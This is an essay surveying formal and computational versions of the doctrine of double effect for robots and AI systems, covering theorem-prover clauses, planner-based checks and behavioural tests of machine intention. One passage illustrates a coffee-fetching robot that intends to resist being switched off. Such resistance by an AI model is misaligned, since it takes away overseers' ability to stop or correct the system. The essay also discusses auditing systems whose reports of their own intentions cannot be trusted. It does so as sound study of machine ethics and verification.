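Berreby and colleagues in 2015, and Pereira and Saptawijaya in 2016, had already written versions of the doctrine that a computer could run. Both used logic programming, in which a program consists of facts and if-then rules. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord thought logic programming was too weak, because double effect depends on what an agent believes and intends, and ordinary logic handles states of mind badly.

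They illustrate the problem with a murder. An agent knows that the killer is the owner of the knife but does not know that Moe is the killer, and Moe in fact owns the knife. If "knows" works like any other predicate, we may replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" wherever it occurs, since they are the same man. Then the agent knows that Moe is the killer, which contradicts the assumption that he does not. In classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, including that any act is permitted, so a robot could not safely reason this way.

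The usual remedy is a modal logic, whose operators for knowing, believing and so on block such substitutions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord used one called the deontic cognitive event calculus. "Deontic" refers to duties and "cognitive" to states of mind, while the event calculus is an older logic for describing how actions change the world. The doctrine needs only a few of its expressions:

- $\mathbf{B}(a,t,\phi)$: agent $a$ believes at time $t$ that $\phi$ is true.
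- $\mathbf{I}(a,t,\phi)$: agent $a$ intends at time $t$ that $\phi$ be true.
- $\mathbf{O}(a,t,\sigma,\chi)$: in situation $\sigma$, agent $a$ ought at time $t$ to bring about $\chi$. An act is forbidden if the agent ought to refrain from it.
- $Holds(f,t)$: the fluent $f$ is true at time $t$. A fluent is a fact that can change, such as a person's being dead or a trolley's being at a certain point on the track.

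One rule makes an agent intend to do what a duty requires if the agent believes it is in a certain situation, believes it has the duty in that situation, and really has the duty. Other rules make agents believe everything that follows logically from their beliefs, which is a large idealisation. The calculus has no matching rule for intentions, which keeps foreseen harm separate from intended harm. An agent can intend to save five people and believe that doing so will kill a sixth without intending the death.

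The proofs come from a program called ShadowProver. *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) explains it in more detail. ShadowProver replaces each statement about a state of mind or a duty with a single opaque symbol and passes the result to an ordinary theorem prover called SNARK. If SNARK finds no proof, ShadowProver applies the special rules for belief and obligation, adds any new statements they yield, and tries again. It stops when it has a proof or when the rules yield nothing new. In 2019 the team had not yet proved that this method is sound (it derives only what follows from the rules) and complete (it can derive everything that follows from them).

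### The formal clauses

The program treats the effects of an act as fluents. A utility function, written $\mu$, gives each fluent a number at each moment, positive for good effects and negative for bad ones. An act complies with the doctrine up to the horizon $H$ if it satisfies these clauses:

1. F1, the act condition: the background facts do not prove that the agent ought to refrain from the act in this situation.
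2. F2, the proportion condition: the net utility of the act, added up over every moment to the horizon, is greater than a positive number $\gamma$ (gamma).
3. F3, the intention condition: the agent intends at least one good effect (F3a), and the background facts do not prove that it intends any bad effect (F3b).
4. F4, the means condition: the background facts prove that no bad effect is a means to a good one.

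In symbols, the proportion clause requires that

$$\sum_{y=t+1}^{H}\left(\sum_{f\in\alpha_I}\mu(f,y)-\sum_{f\in\alpha_T}\mu(f,y)\right)>\gamma$$

where $\alpha_I$ is the set of fluents that the act starts and $\alpha_T$ the set that it ends. Starting a bad state lowers the total. Ending one raises it, because subtracting a negative number is the same as adding.

F2, F3a and F4 need a proof, but F1 and F3b are satisfied whenever the program fails to find one. The robot therefore has permission if the programmer forgets to list a prohibition, and it could also have permission if a prohibition takes too long to derive. No procedure can settle every question of provability in first-order logic, as Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge, so a prover on a working robot has to stop some searches before they finish. Under F1 and F3b, an unfinished search counts in favour of the act.

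They add, in a remark beside F3a, that the proportion clause should still hold after we remove every good effect except the intended one. Suppose a bystander turns a trolley away from five people and onto one, but only because his friend is among the five. If each life is worth one point, the intended good and the harm are one point each, so the net is zero and he may not turn the trolley. Mangan's traditional wording contains no such limit on which benefits count.

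### Finding the means by deleting the victim

The event calculus cannot express that one effect is a means to another, so Govindarajulu and Bringsjord added an operator for it. To test whether a bad effect is a means to a later good one, the program finds every person and object named in the bad effect, deletes all the background statements that mention any of them, and tries to derive the good effect again. The harm was a side effect if the derivation still succeeds and a means if it fails. In their example of a stone thrown at a window, the window stays whole without the stone, so throwing the stone is a means to breaking the window.

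This test removes the whole person, whereas Bennett's removed only the harm. That helps with Bennett's terror bomber, who needs civilians only to look dead. Without civilians, nobody looks dead and morale does not collapse, so the program classifies their deaths as a means, as defenders of the doctrine want.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call the definition "far from perfect" and say it becomes unintuitive when the two effects involve the same object. If someone hits a window with a bat, the program deletes the window along with the bat. This would be a serious fault in medicine. An amputation wounds a patient and saves her life, but once the program has deleted every statement about her, it cannot derive that she survives. It would presumably count the wound as a means and forbid the operation. F4 also applies to any effect with a negative utility, so it makes no exception for lesser harms.

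The definition can also be too lenient when the victim is the source of the danger. For example, a patient may have an infection that will kill five others unless a robot kills him first. If we delete every statement about him, there is no infection and the five live. Under the definition, his death is therefore a side effect, and the robot is permitted to kill him unless doing so is already on the list of forbidden acts. The trolley cases do not reveal this fault because the man on the bridge endangers nobody.

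### Switch and Footbridge, clause by clause

In the usual version of both cases, five people are on the main track and one person is elsewhere. If each death has a utility of −1 and is counted once instead of at every moment, the net utility of the act is −1 − (−5) = 4, because it causes one death and prevents five. Gamma is 2 in this example. The robot has a duty to save the five, and nothing in its background facts forbids throwing switches or pushing people.

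| | Switch | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| F1, act | passes: no proof of a prohibition | passes: no proof of a prohibition |
| F2, proportion | passes: 4 is greater than 2 | passes: 4 is greater than 2 |
| F3a, good effect intended | passes: the robot intends that the five not die | passes: the robot intends that the five not die |
| F3b, bad effect not intended | passes: no proof that it intends the death | passes: no proof that it intends the death |
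| F4, means | passes: without the man on the spur, the five still live | fails: without the heavy man, the five die |

The failure in Footbridge comes about as follows.

1. From the full set of facts, the program derives that the push puts the man in front of the trolley, that the collision kills him and stops the trolley, and that the five are still alive afterwards.
2. The bad effect is the man's death, and he is the only person or object it names.
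3. The program deletes every statement that mentions him, including the statement that he is on the track.
4. From the remaining facts, it derives that the trolley keeps going and kills the five.
5. The good effect has disappeared, so the man's death was a means to it. F4 requires a proof that the death was not a means, and there is none.

In Switch, the same deletion leaves an empty spur. The trolley still turns onto it and the five still live.

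The push would be forbidden even if it saved more people. With 500 people on the main track, the net utility would be 499, but F4 would still fail. If gamma were 4 in the original case, the robot could not even throw the switch, because the net utility must exceed gamma. The intention clause does not distinguish the two acts, so without F4 the program would permit the push.

The formula gives an act credit for the bad states it ends, but the five are still alive when the robot acts, so strictly speaking it ends none of their deaths. We have to count a death that would otherwise have happened as one that the act removes. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord simulated each case with and without the act, so we can compare the outcomes.

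### The simulations of 2017

Their own cases have two people on the main track instead of five. The trolley moves one position along the track at each moment, and the two people stand at positions 4 and 5. In Switch, the trolley can leave the main track at position 3, and a third person stands three positions along the other track. In Footbridge, the agent pushes that person onto the main track at position 3. Each death has a utility of −1 at every moment, everything else has a utility of 0, and gamma is 0.5.

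The background facts came to 39 statements for Switch and 38 for Footbridge. Simulating the events took about 0.6 seconds in each case when the agent did nothing, and 1.1 seconds for Switch and 0.8 for Footbridge when it acted. ShadowProver took 0.57 seconds to check the act and intention clauses for both cases together. Checking the means clause took 0.49 seconds for Switch and 0.055 for Footbridge. The total was a little over four seconds. That is fast enough to show that the method runs, but describing a real street would take far more than 39 statements, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord expect efficiency problems as the logic grows.

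The simulations show that the formal clauses reproduce the standard verdicts on two textbook cases. The simulations are weaker evidence that the clauses capture the doctrine, because Govindarajulu and Bringsjord chose a definition of means that would let them simulate such cases.

### Who supplies the numbers and the prohibitions

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord assume that a utility function already exists, so the program does not have to calculate how bad a death is. They say the obvious way to get such a function is to have a machine learn it, but cite arguments that this would be very hard. Their simulations assign a value only to deaths, not to injuries, fear or damage to the trolley.

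Gamma is also a free choice, and its meaning depends on the horizon. Because the formula counts a death at every moment, saving two people by killing one gains one point per moment. A gamma of 0.5 allows this at any horizon. With a gamma of 5, the same act would fail at a horizon of four moments and pass at a horizon of six. Unless gamma is raised to match, a longer horizon makes the proportion clause easier to satisfy.

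The formula also compares the difference between benefit and harm with a threshold and ignores their ratio, so killing 100 people to save 101 scores the same as killing one to save two. Many people who accept the second trade would hesitate over the first. The formula leaves out how certain a harm is and how close it is to the act, both of which mattered to the Salmanticenses. It treats every effect as certain, so the programmer has to enter a one per cent risk of death as a death, as nothing, or as some figure worked out beforehand.

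The list of forbidden acts also comes from outside. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord refer to a hierarchy of acts that Bringsjord published separately. If a programmer follows Thomson and lists the shove itself as forbidden, Footbridge fails F1 as well as F4. The verdict would be the same, but the robot would explain it differently and might act differently in a case where it could use someone without touching him.

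*Embedded ethics* raises a similar difficulty. It applies several formal ethical frameworks, including double effect, to an invented dilemma about a drone, and lists the points where the designers rely on their own judgment. A logical proof cannot remove these choices, but it requires the designers to write them down, so other people can see the value of gamma and argue about it.

### Building on the principle, or checking from outside

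Govindarajulu and Bringsjord propose two uses for the formal clauses. An engineer can build a robot on them from the start, so that it reasons in the calculus and considers only acts that comply. Alternatively, the clauses can form a separate layer that checks a system somebody else has built, much as software verification tools check other programs. That system could be a planner, a neural network or a hybrid.

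An outside check needs some access to the system. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars with the same utilities and the same available actions. Each has to hit either a person or a dog, and both hit the dog. One car has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can, so its act fails the intention clause while the other car's identical act passes. An observer who saw only the collisions could not tell which car had that intention. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord therefore require that an examiner can at least establish what the system intends and which acts are forbidden to it, which they call the gray box requirement. They think it is impossible to verify a complete black box, which shows only its inputs and outputs. We could have the system report its intentions, but then we would have to trust its report.

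A utility function cannot replace information about intentions. Winning a million dollars has a high utility for most people, yet few intend to do it, because they know they almost certainly can't. The examiner also needs a description of the world, written in logic, from which the program can delete people. If the system does not contain one, somebody has to write it, and the verdict will depend on how well that person describes the situation.

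Govindarajulu and Bringsjord sketch how the check might work on two common kinds of system. The first is a planner in the style of STRIPS, a classic method that represents a state of the world as a set of facts. Each action has preconditions, and it adds some facts and deletes others. The planner looks for a sequence of actions that reaches a given goal, so we can identify what it intends from that goal. One effect counts as a means to another if it is a precondition of some action in the plan and a later action produces the other effect.

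This definition seems to fail in Footbridge. If the programmer describes the push as a single action that kills the man and stops the trolley, his death is not a precondition of anything, so the definition does not count it as a means. Splitting the push into steps does not obviously help, because stopping the trolley requires a heavy body on the track, whether dead or alive. The problem of closeness therefore recurs when the programmer writes the preconditions.

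The second sketch concerns a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a standard model of an agent that cannot see the full state of the world and chooses actions to earn as much reward as possible. The agent has no other aim, and its states are not divided into good and bad parts. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest describing each state by a set of variables, assigning a utility to each variable's value, and adding the utilities to get the reward. The designer would also mark certain states as goals, which would supply the agent's intentions. They do not say how to test whether a harm is used as a means in such a model, so a check based on this sketch would still lack the clause that distinguishes Switch from Footbridge. They describe both sketches as preliminary.

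### The wish not to face the choice

The fifth condition in the informal list behind the program is that, if an act has bad effects, the agent would rather the situation were different, so that it did not have to act. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord thought that this captures something important about when people use double effect, and they cite a 1988 article by Haig Khatchadourian in support. They left it out of the program because it requires reasoning about what would happen if circumstances were different. They also explain the condition as meaning that the act is unavoidable, which is a different requirement, since a person can regret a harm that he could easily have avoided.

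Later that year, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) formalised the clause in two parts in *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic*. The agent must want to be in a different situation, one that offers at least one act that is neither forbidden nor harmful. It must also believe that it would not perform the harmful act there. To prove a statement of the form "if A were true, B would be true", the program looks for background facts that are consistent with A and, together with A, prove B. On the trolley cases, proving the wish took about 0.8 seconds and proving the belief took about 8.4 seconds. On 16 separate small problems with at most 15 premises each, such proofs took 2.5 seconds on average and at most 11 seconds.

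The rule for these statements is too permissive, because a proof can use any consistent part of the facts. Suppose that Ann lives only in Paris and Bob only in Rome. If we keep the fact about Bob, we can prove that if they lived in the same city, Ann would live in Rome. If we keep the fact about Ann instead, we can prove that she would live in Paris. In the same way, a proof that a robot would not do harm in a better situation does not rule out a proof that it would.

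The clause also does little to restrict the robot. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord derive the wish and the belief from general axioms about situations and what agents do when they have a harmless option. Any robot with these axioms would seem to satisfy the clause in every dilemma of this kind, so the clause would never rule out an act. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call their version of the wish a first formulation of a complex mental state and say it may need drastic changes.

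The clause also doesn't require the robot to look for a less harmful way to act, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests could be an explicit extra condition. F1 to F4 apply to one act at a time. Suppose five people are on the main track, and a switch can send the trolley onto a spur with one person or a spur with two. With one point per life and a gamma of 2, the net gains are 4 and 3, so both choices pass and the robot is allowed to kill two people when it could have killed one. Govindarajulu and colleagues wrote in 2019 that a reasoner for ethics should be able to find the most ethical action available, but the clauses they gave still applied to each act separately.

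Their 2019 version, which also makes an exception for self-sacrifice, reworded two other clauses so that the agent must believe that the act is not forbidden and that its net utility exceeds gamma. A robot that wrongly believes a spur is empty can therefore kill someone there and still comply with the doctrine. This is a reasonable standard for judging the robot's reasoning, but a person deciding whether to let the robot onto the railway will also want to know how often its beliefs are true.

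### Guns that lock and a building that may be empty

Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More*, proposed putting this kind of reasoning into guns. They imagine how a mass shooting at a Walmart in El Paso, Texas, could have gone differently. In the car park, an AI system in the attacker's rifle would lock the weapon. The police officers' guns, which have the same kind of system, would still fire.

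They simulated each half of the story on an ordinary laptop. In one, the program proved in less than a second that the attacker's gun must lock. In the other, the police shoot the attacker to save four officers. Double effect permits this shot, so their gun must not lock, which the program took three seconds to prove.

The proof that the gun must lock assumes that killing is wrong because it removes a person's chance of reaching any of his goals. Formally, one person prevents another from reaching a goal if four things hold: he knows that the other has the goal and intends to reach it, he knows that the other will take a step that leads to it unless he interferes, he knows that his own act will block the goal, and he performs that act. Preventing someone in this sense is forbidden unless double effect overrides the ban. This is an odd description of a mass shooting, because a man who fires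 into a crowd may know nothing about any particular stranger's plans, in which case the definition does not apply to him.

Bringsjord and colleagues do not show whether the police shot satisfies each clause. The means condition is the doubtful one, since the officers stop the attack by shooting the attacker. If the program used the 2017 definition, the shot would probably pass for the same reason as killing the infected patient, because nobody would be in danger if the attacker were deleted from the scenario. Most people would permit the shot because the man is trying to murder someone, but his intent is not a factor in the deletion test.

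The proposal also requires the system to find out what a human being intends and which uses of the weapon are forbidden. In the simulations, the programmers supply these facts. A rifle in a real car park would have to determine, before its user fired, whether he was attacking someone or defending himself. Bringsjord and colleagues answer two more practical objections. The first is that some manufacturers would sell guns without the system. They reply that AI elsewhere, such as in a city's sensor network, could spot these weapons on the way. The second is that hackers could remove the system. They reply that the ethical controls could be built into the hardware, but admit that this would be a real challenge.

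In *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, from the same year, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola examined where a machine's facts come from. In their scenario, a military squad hears that terrorists are using a former hospital to prepare an attack on civilians, and wants to know whether it may destroy the building. Drones and a wall-penetrating radar send conflicting reports about who is inside. A supervising program must resolve the conflict, and it grades beliefs partly by how many of the other agents share them.

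Only the proportion clause is at issue here. Bringsjord and colleagues say that blowing up a structure is not generally forbidden in itself, that the intention clauses depend on who carries out the act, and that prior knowledge can settle the means clause. The utilities are fixed in advance as positive if there are attackers and no civilians inside, zero if there are no attackers, and negative if there is any civilian. This avoids the hardest question about proportion, because the utility is negative whether one civilian is inside or fifty, and however many people the attackers would otherwise kill.

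### Later work, to 2026

The 2017 program had no way to represent uncertainty. *Strength Factors* (2017) gave this family of logics a system for grading how strongly an agent believes something, and the hospital study built on it. The published trolley proofs still treat every fact as certain.

Few researchers have worked on formal versions of double effect. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, found 49 papers describing 48 machines with some ethical theory built in. Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022), in *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems*, sorted 60 papers by the ethical principles they used and listed three that had put double effect into an applied framework, including Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's. A separate line of work, starting with the HERA software of Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017), uses causal models instead of a theorem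 prover. Dennis (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describes Juno, a newer system of that type, and gives an example in which a smart home would not evacuate.

More recent projects have tried other foundations. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) notes that no ethical theory is accepted widely enough for engineers to just implement it, and proposes a module that reasons about moral obligations inside a system that learns by trial and error. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) gives a logic for Kant's rule of acting only on principles that everyone could follow. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord wrote in 2017 that they had said little about how their clauses would work with a machine that learns, and that it was unclear whether existing methods could learn a principle as intricate as double effect. Eight years later,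 *Towards Developing Ethical Reasoners* (2025) still called it an open challenge to combine sophisticated ethical theories with adaptive learning systems in one architecture.

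## What counts as a machine's intention

Applying the intention condition to a machine requires identifying the machine's intention, and it is not obvious what counts as one. The 2017 logic avoided this problem because its programmers supplied the robot's duties and the program derived the robot's intentions from them. Other researchers identify a machine's intention with the goal of its plan, or infer it from how the machine would have acted in other circumstances. Perhaps only the people who design and deploy the machine intend anything. The choice among these views matters most when nobody can determine a system's goals from its code, as with most systems that learn their behaviour from data.

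### Intentions as entries in a model

Bentzen (2016), in *The principle of double effect applied to ethical dilemmas of social robots*, gave the doctrine a formal semantics, which specifies when statements about actions, causes, intentions and utilities are true. He drew on Judea Pearl's work on causation and John Horty's work on the logic of action. Once someone has modeled the situation, the doctrine permits an act if a certain formula is true in the model. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017), in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, then included the doctrine in a software library for robots, alongside utilitarianism and other ethical principles.

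Dennis describes a model with the same components. It lists the available actions, the background facts, the possible consequences, the mechanisms that connect them, the agent's intentions, and a utility for every action, fact and consequence. The mechanisms are common-sense rules, such as that the lights will be on if someone turns them on. Within a model, the possible situations differ only in which action the agent selects. A program can therefore select an action, follow the mechanisms to its consequences, and compare those with the agent's intentions and the utilities.

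The example of the smart home that fails to help people evacuate comes from a model of this kind. The house is on fire, there is no daylight, and the system controls the lights. Its designers gave lit lamps a negative utility because they use electricity. If the model also includes light as a cause of people getting out, then the lit lamps are a bad effect that is the means to a good one, and the means condition forbids turning them on. Like the 2017 logic, the formula makes no exception for trivial harms.

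### Two robots and a hole

Bentzen applied his semantics to a dilemma that Alan Winfield, a roboticist at UWE Bristol, had staged with real robots and described in Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014). One robot, the A-robot (named after Isaac Asimov), used an internal simulation of itself and its surroundings to predict the results of its own actions and of the other robots' movements. The other robots, called H-robots, represented humans and drove straight towards a virtual hole that they could not detect. The team gave the A-robot the hole's location.

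The A-robot had its own destination and one ethical rule. If the human would be equally safe whatever the A-robot did, it chose an action that was safe for itself. Otherwise it chose the action with the least dangerous outcome for the human, even if that risked a collision. With a single H-robot on the pitch, the A-robot left its route every time, intercepted the H-robot and then resumed its journey.

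Winfield's team then added a second H-robot and arranged the start so that the A-robot would detect both at about the same time. They gave it no rule for choosing between them, partly because they thought ethicists, not engineers, should write one. In 33 runs, the A-robot saved one H-robot 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times. In the runs where it saved neither, it had enough time to save one, but it set off towards one H-robot, detected the other, changed course and ran out of time.

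Suppose that, in a model of Bentzen's type, the A-robot can head for the first H-robot, head for the second, or carry on to its destination. Each rescue is worth 1 and each fall −1, and there is time for only one rescue. If the A-robot heads for the first H-robot, it intends a good effect and no bad one, and the second H-robot's fall contributes nothing to the rescue. The same reasoning applies if it heads for the second. If it carries on to its destination, it fails the requirement to intend a good effect.

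The proportion condition is harder to apply. The second H-robot would also have fallen if the A-robot had carried on to its destination, so compared with carrying on, the rescue causes one good effect and no harm. But under a rule that adds up the values of everything true at the end, the total is 1 − 1 = 0. This is not a net benefit, so the rule would forbid the rescue.

A modeller also has to write the intentions into the model. The real A-robot's program contained a destination and a rule for ranking outcomes, but no record that it moved in order to save anyone. The modeller can reasonably add that record, since the rule explains why the robot changed course, but the intention condition then applies to the modeller's description of the robot.

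Double effect would not have prevented the 14 failures either. It permits either rescue and does not rank the two, so a robot that reconsiders at every moment can keep switching between them until both H-robots fall. On Bratman's account, an intention settles what to do and rules out incompatible plans. The A-robot had nothing that did this.

### Testing a whole plan

Checking one action at a time can also make a robot too cautious. It may refuse a step that makes things worse for a moment, although a much better result depends on it. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, therefore apply ethical principles to complete plans. Their planning system starts from a set of facts and looks for a sequence of actions that makes certain goal facts true. Events outside the robot's control, such as a tram moving forward, happen at set times. A plan satisfies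 double effect if it meets five requirements:

1. No action in the plan has a negative utility in itself.
2. At least one goal fact is good.
3. No goal fact is bad.
4. No bad fact that holds at the end is a means to a goal fact.
5. The utilities of all the facts that hold at the end add up to more than zero.

The robot's intentions are its goal facts, so the program can check them by reading a list. To test whether a harm is a means, the program deletes the harmful effect from the plan and runs the plan again. If a goal fact no longer comes true, the harm was a means. Deleting only the harm, rather than the victim as Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's program does, corrects the verdict on the infected patient. When his death is deleted, he lives and infects the five, so his death counts as a means.

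The deletion is more complicated when several actions in a plan have the same effect. Suppose a plan switches on a lamp and lights a candle so that someone can see an object. If the program deletes the light from only one of these actions, the person can still see the object by the other. The program has to delete the light from both to detect that it was a means. But deleting every occurrence doesn't always work. If a plan presses a toggle switch twice, the lamp's final state changes when one press is deleted but not when both are. The program therefore has to consider every combination of deletions.

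This makes the test hard to compute. Lindner and colleagues proved that checking a plan against double effect is co-NP-complete. Checking one well-chosen combination of deletions can quickly show that a plan is impermissible, but no known method can always show quickly that a plan is permissible. Their proof translates a standard logic puzzle, 3SAT, into plans. Each way of filling in the puzzle with "true" and "false" corresponds to a way of deleting effects, so a fast test for plans would also solve every such puzzle quickly.

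Only the means condition is computationally hard to check. The other four requirements take polynomial time, which grows manageably with the length of the plan. Computer scientists believe that checking a plan against utilitarianism, which is PSPACE-complete, is harder still, since the program must confirm that no other plan could reach a better state. The worst case for the means condition may be rare. If 20 actions in a plan have the same harmful effect, there are over a million combinations of deletions to try, but if only one action causes a death, there is only one deletion to try.

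A more serious weakness is that the verdict still depends on how someone describes the case, as it did in the 2017 sketch for planners. In Lindner and colleagues' Footbridge model, a single fact represents the man being dead on the track, so deleting it puts him back on the bridge and his death counts as a means. If his position and health were separate facts, deleting his death would mean he would still stop the tram, but alive, and the plan would pass the means condition. The push would still fail in their model because they also gave pushing itself a negative utility.

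The fifth requirement depends only on the final state, not on what would otherwise have happened. A robot that can rescue only one of three drowning people scores 1 − 2 = −1, so it may not attempt the rescue, even though its plan harms nobody. The total also depends on who is included in the model. A plan that saves one person and kills two as a side effect scores −1 and fails, but it scores 9 and passes if the modeller adds ten bystanders who were never in danger and counts each survival as 1. Comparing the final state with the result of doing nothing would correct both errors.

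Treating goals as intentions suits a planner because somebody gives it an explicit goal. Like Mangan's reading of the intention condition, this approach doesn't count means as intended, so the means condition has to exclude every harmful method. A trained neural network has no list of goal facts. An auditor could use its instructions or training reward instead, but these record what people wanted the system to do, and it may have learned to do something else.

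### What the agent would have done otherwise

In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) define intention using counterfactuals, without needing a list of goals. They start from the idea that an agent intends a result of an act if the agent would not have acted had the act made no difference to that result. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility, the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. To calculate what the agent would have done, they fix the result as it would be after the act, and check whether some alternative is then at least as good for the agent.

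In one example, Louis plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus will have lunch with Sibella. Rufus stands between Louis and an inheritance. His death is worth 100 to Louis, and Sibella's is worth nothing. If we leave out the risk of prison, the calculation is as follows.

1. Planting the bomb scores 100 and not planting it scores 0, so Louis plants it.
2. Suppose Rufus will die whatever Louis does. Not planting the bomb now scores 100 as well, so Louis has no reason to plant it. He intends Rufus's death.
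3. Suppose instead that Sibella will die whatever Louis does. Not planting the bomb still scores 0, so he plants it. Her death is a side effect.

Suppose each death is worth 50 to Louis. If one of them would happen anyway, not planting the bomb is worth only 50 to him, so he still plants it. The simple test would then imply that he intends neither death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore look for the smallest set of results that would remove his reason to act if they were all guaranteed anyway. Here the set contains both deaths, so he intends both.

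In the trolley cases, the definition gives the usual verdict on Switch. The bystander would still throw the switch if the man on the spur were going to survive, so she does not intend his death. The verdict on Loop depends on the model's variables. In this case, from Thomson, the spur rejoins the main track ahead of the five, and the trolley stops only because it hits the man. If the model has separate variables for the collision and the death, the bystander intends the collision but not the death. If it has one variable for both, she intends the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider the single variable appropriate for someone who cannot imagine the collision without the death. This is close to Harman's reply to Bennett and has the same problem, since an agent with a more detailed model of the world intends less harm.

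The result also depends on which alternatives the auditor considers. Suppose a man saves George when he could have done nothing, or saved Tom and Jim but ruined his new shoes. He intends only George's survival if the auditor compares his act with doing nothing, but he also intends to spare his shoes if the auditor compares it with saving Tom and Jim. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner recommend including the option that society regards as the moral one. An auditor who compared a robot's act only with inaction could miss that the robot chose a worse rescue to avoid damage to itself.

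In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) found a fault in the last step of this definition, which takes the intended outcome to be the best one the agent thinks possible. They imagine a recommender system that tries to maximise the time a user spends watching. Occasionally the user falls asleep with the app running. This is the best outcome for the system, but the system can't cause it. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the system intends the user's watching only in the cases where he falls asleep, and not in those where it shows him something addictive.

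Ward and colleagues instead say that an agent intends a result if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to produce the same result. They apply this test separately to each set of circumstances the agent might be in, and prove that an agent can then intend only what it believes its decision causes. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He would leave the garage alone if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still burn it down if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intends to get the money but not to destroy the car. Under some legal definitions, he intends the loss of the car "indirectly", much like Bentham's oblique intention, but double effect requires the narrower sense.

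This definition covers means as well as ends. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, to operate the machine, and to resist anyone who tries to switch it off first, because it would skip any of these steps if the result were guaranteed. A machine that uses a death as a means therefore fails both the intention and means conditions, whereas a planner judged only by its goal facts would pass the first.

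### Inferring intentions from behaviour

The calculations so far require the agent's beliefs and utilities, which nobody can read directly from a trained network. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural definition, under which a system intended a result if it changes what it does when an examiner guarantees that result from outside. They prove that this definition agrees with the calculated one if the system chooses the best policy under every such intervention and changes its policy only when doing so strictly increases its utility. Real systems satisfy these assumptions approximately at best.

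Ward and colleagues' clearest example is CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. Other researchers had trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin directly in front of the agent, it ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Guaranteeing the coin made no difference to its behavior, so it had not intended to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many different places did change course for them. Anyone who inferred the first agent's intention from the purpose of its training would have been wrong. Ward and colleagues point out that a full test would also have to guarantee the coin together with every other combination of outcomes. The experiment shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason by itself.

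They also tried the behavioural definition on GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. When a user said he might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin, the model told him to call for emergency help. When he added that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended the aspirin. By the definition, the model had intended him to get help. In another test, they instructed the model to make the user say "banana". It hinted at the fruit until he said the word, and kept hinting if he said "apple" instead. When they told the model that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first tried to get him to say "monkey".

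Another of their tests gave a doubtful result. A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, and it did so. When the user added that he already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Applied mechanically, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended him to learn how to make a bomb. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that it may have understood them all along and the name shifted its priority from being helpful to avoiding harm. The user's added statement was supposed to guarantee that he knew how to make C-4, but it also gave the model new information about the request. The same problem affects any test that changes a language model's circumstances by changing its prompt, including the ambulance test. The tests also used only a few prompts, so they do not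 show how often the method is right.

Double effect needs only one kind of behavioural test, in which examiners make the harm certain to happen anyway and see whether the system still acts. Suppose they put an autonomous weapon in a simulation where an epidemic is about to kill everyone near a munitions plant. A system whose goal is to destroy the plant will still bomb it, but one whose goal is to demoralise the enemy through civilian deaths will have no reason to. Even Bennett's terror bomber, who needs the civilians only to look dead, would call off his raid, because the epidemic would make them look dead. Like Bennett's own test, however, this one does not give the traditional verdict on craniotomy, because the surgeon would still operate on a child who was certain to die.

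Govindarajulu and Bringsjord thought it impossible to verify a complete black box. The behavioural test doesn't require access to the system's code, but the examiner must control the system's circumstances and describe them in the terms the system uses. The system must also behave in the simulation as it would outside it. With an opaque system, the test can provide evidence about what the system intends, which more tests can strengthen or overturn, but it can't provide the kind of proof a theorem prover gives.

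Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their behavioural definition can apply to a very broad range of systems. A thermostat stops heating a room that something else is keeping warm, so by this definition it intends the room to be warm. They say the definition is more appropriate the more a system behaves like a rational agent. The label hardly matters for predicting what a system will do. But double effect attaches moral importance to intention, and it is hard to believe that anything a thermostat does could be wrong because of what it intends.

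### Intentions of the people behind the machine

Moschella and Quinn think intention matters for reasons that concern an agent's character and its attitude to its victims, and a machine may have neither. One response is to apply the intention condition only to the people who design or deploy the machine. But the view that the machine's own objectives do not matter morally leads to a troubling argument about a robot on the footbridge.

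1. When a person pushes the heavy man, part of what makes the act wrong is a fact about that person, who treats the man as a means.
2. A robot has objectives, but it cannot treat anyone as a means in the morally important sense, because it cannot recognise people as having rights.
3. When a robot pushes the man, this reason against the push is therefore missing.
4. The push saves five lives at the cost of one, so without that reason it is permissible.
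5. If the robot may push him, people may put it on the bridge to do so.

People could then have a machine do what they are not permitted to do themselves. This conclusion is hard to accept, but it is not obvious which step is wrong.

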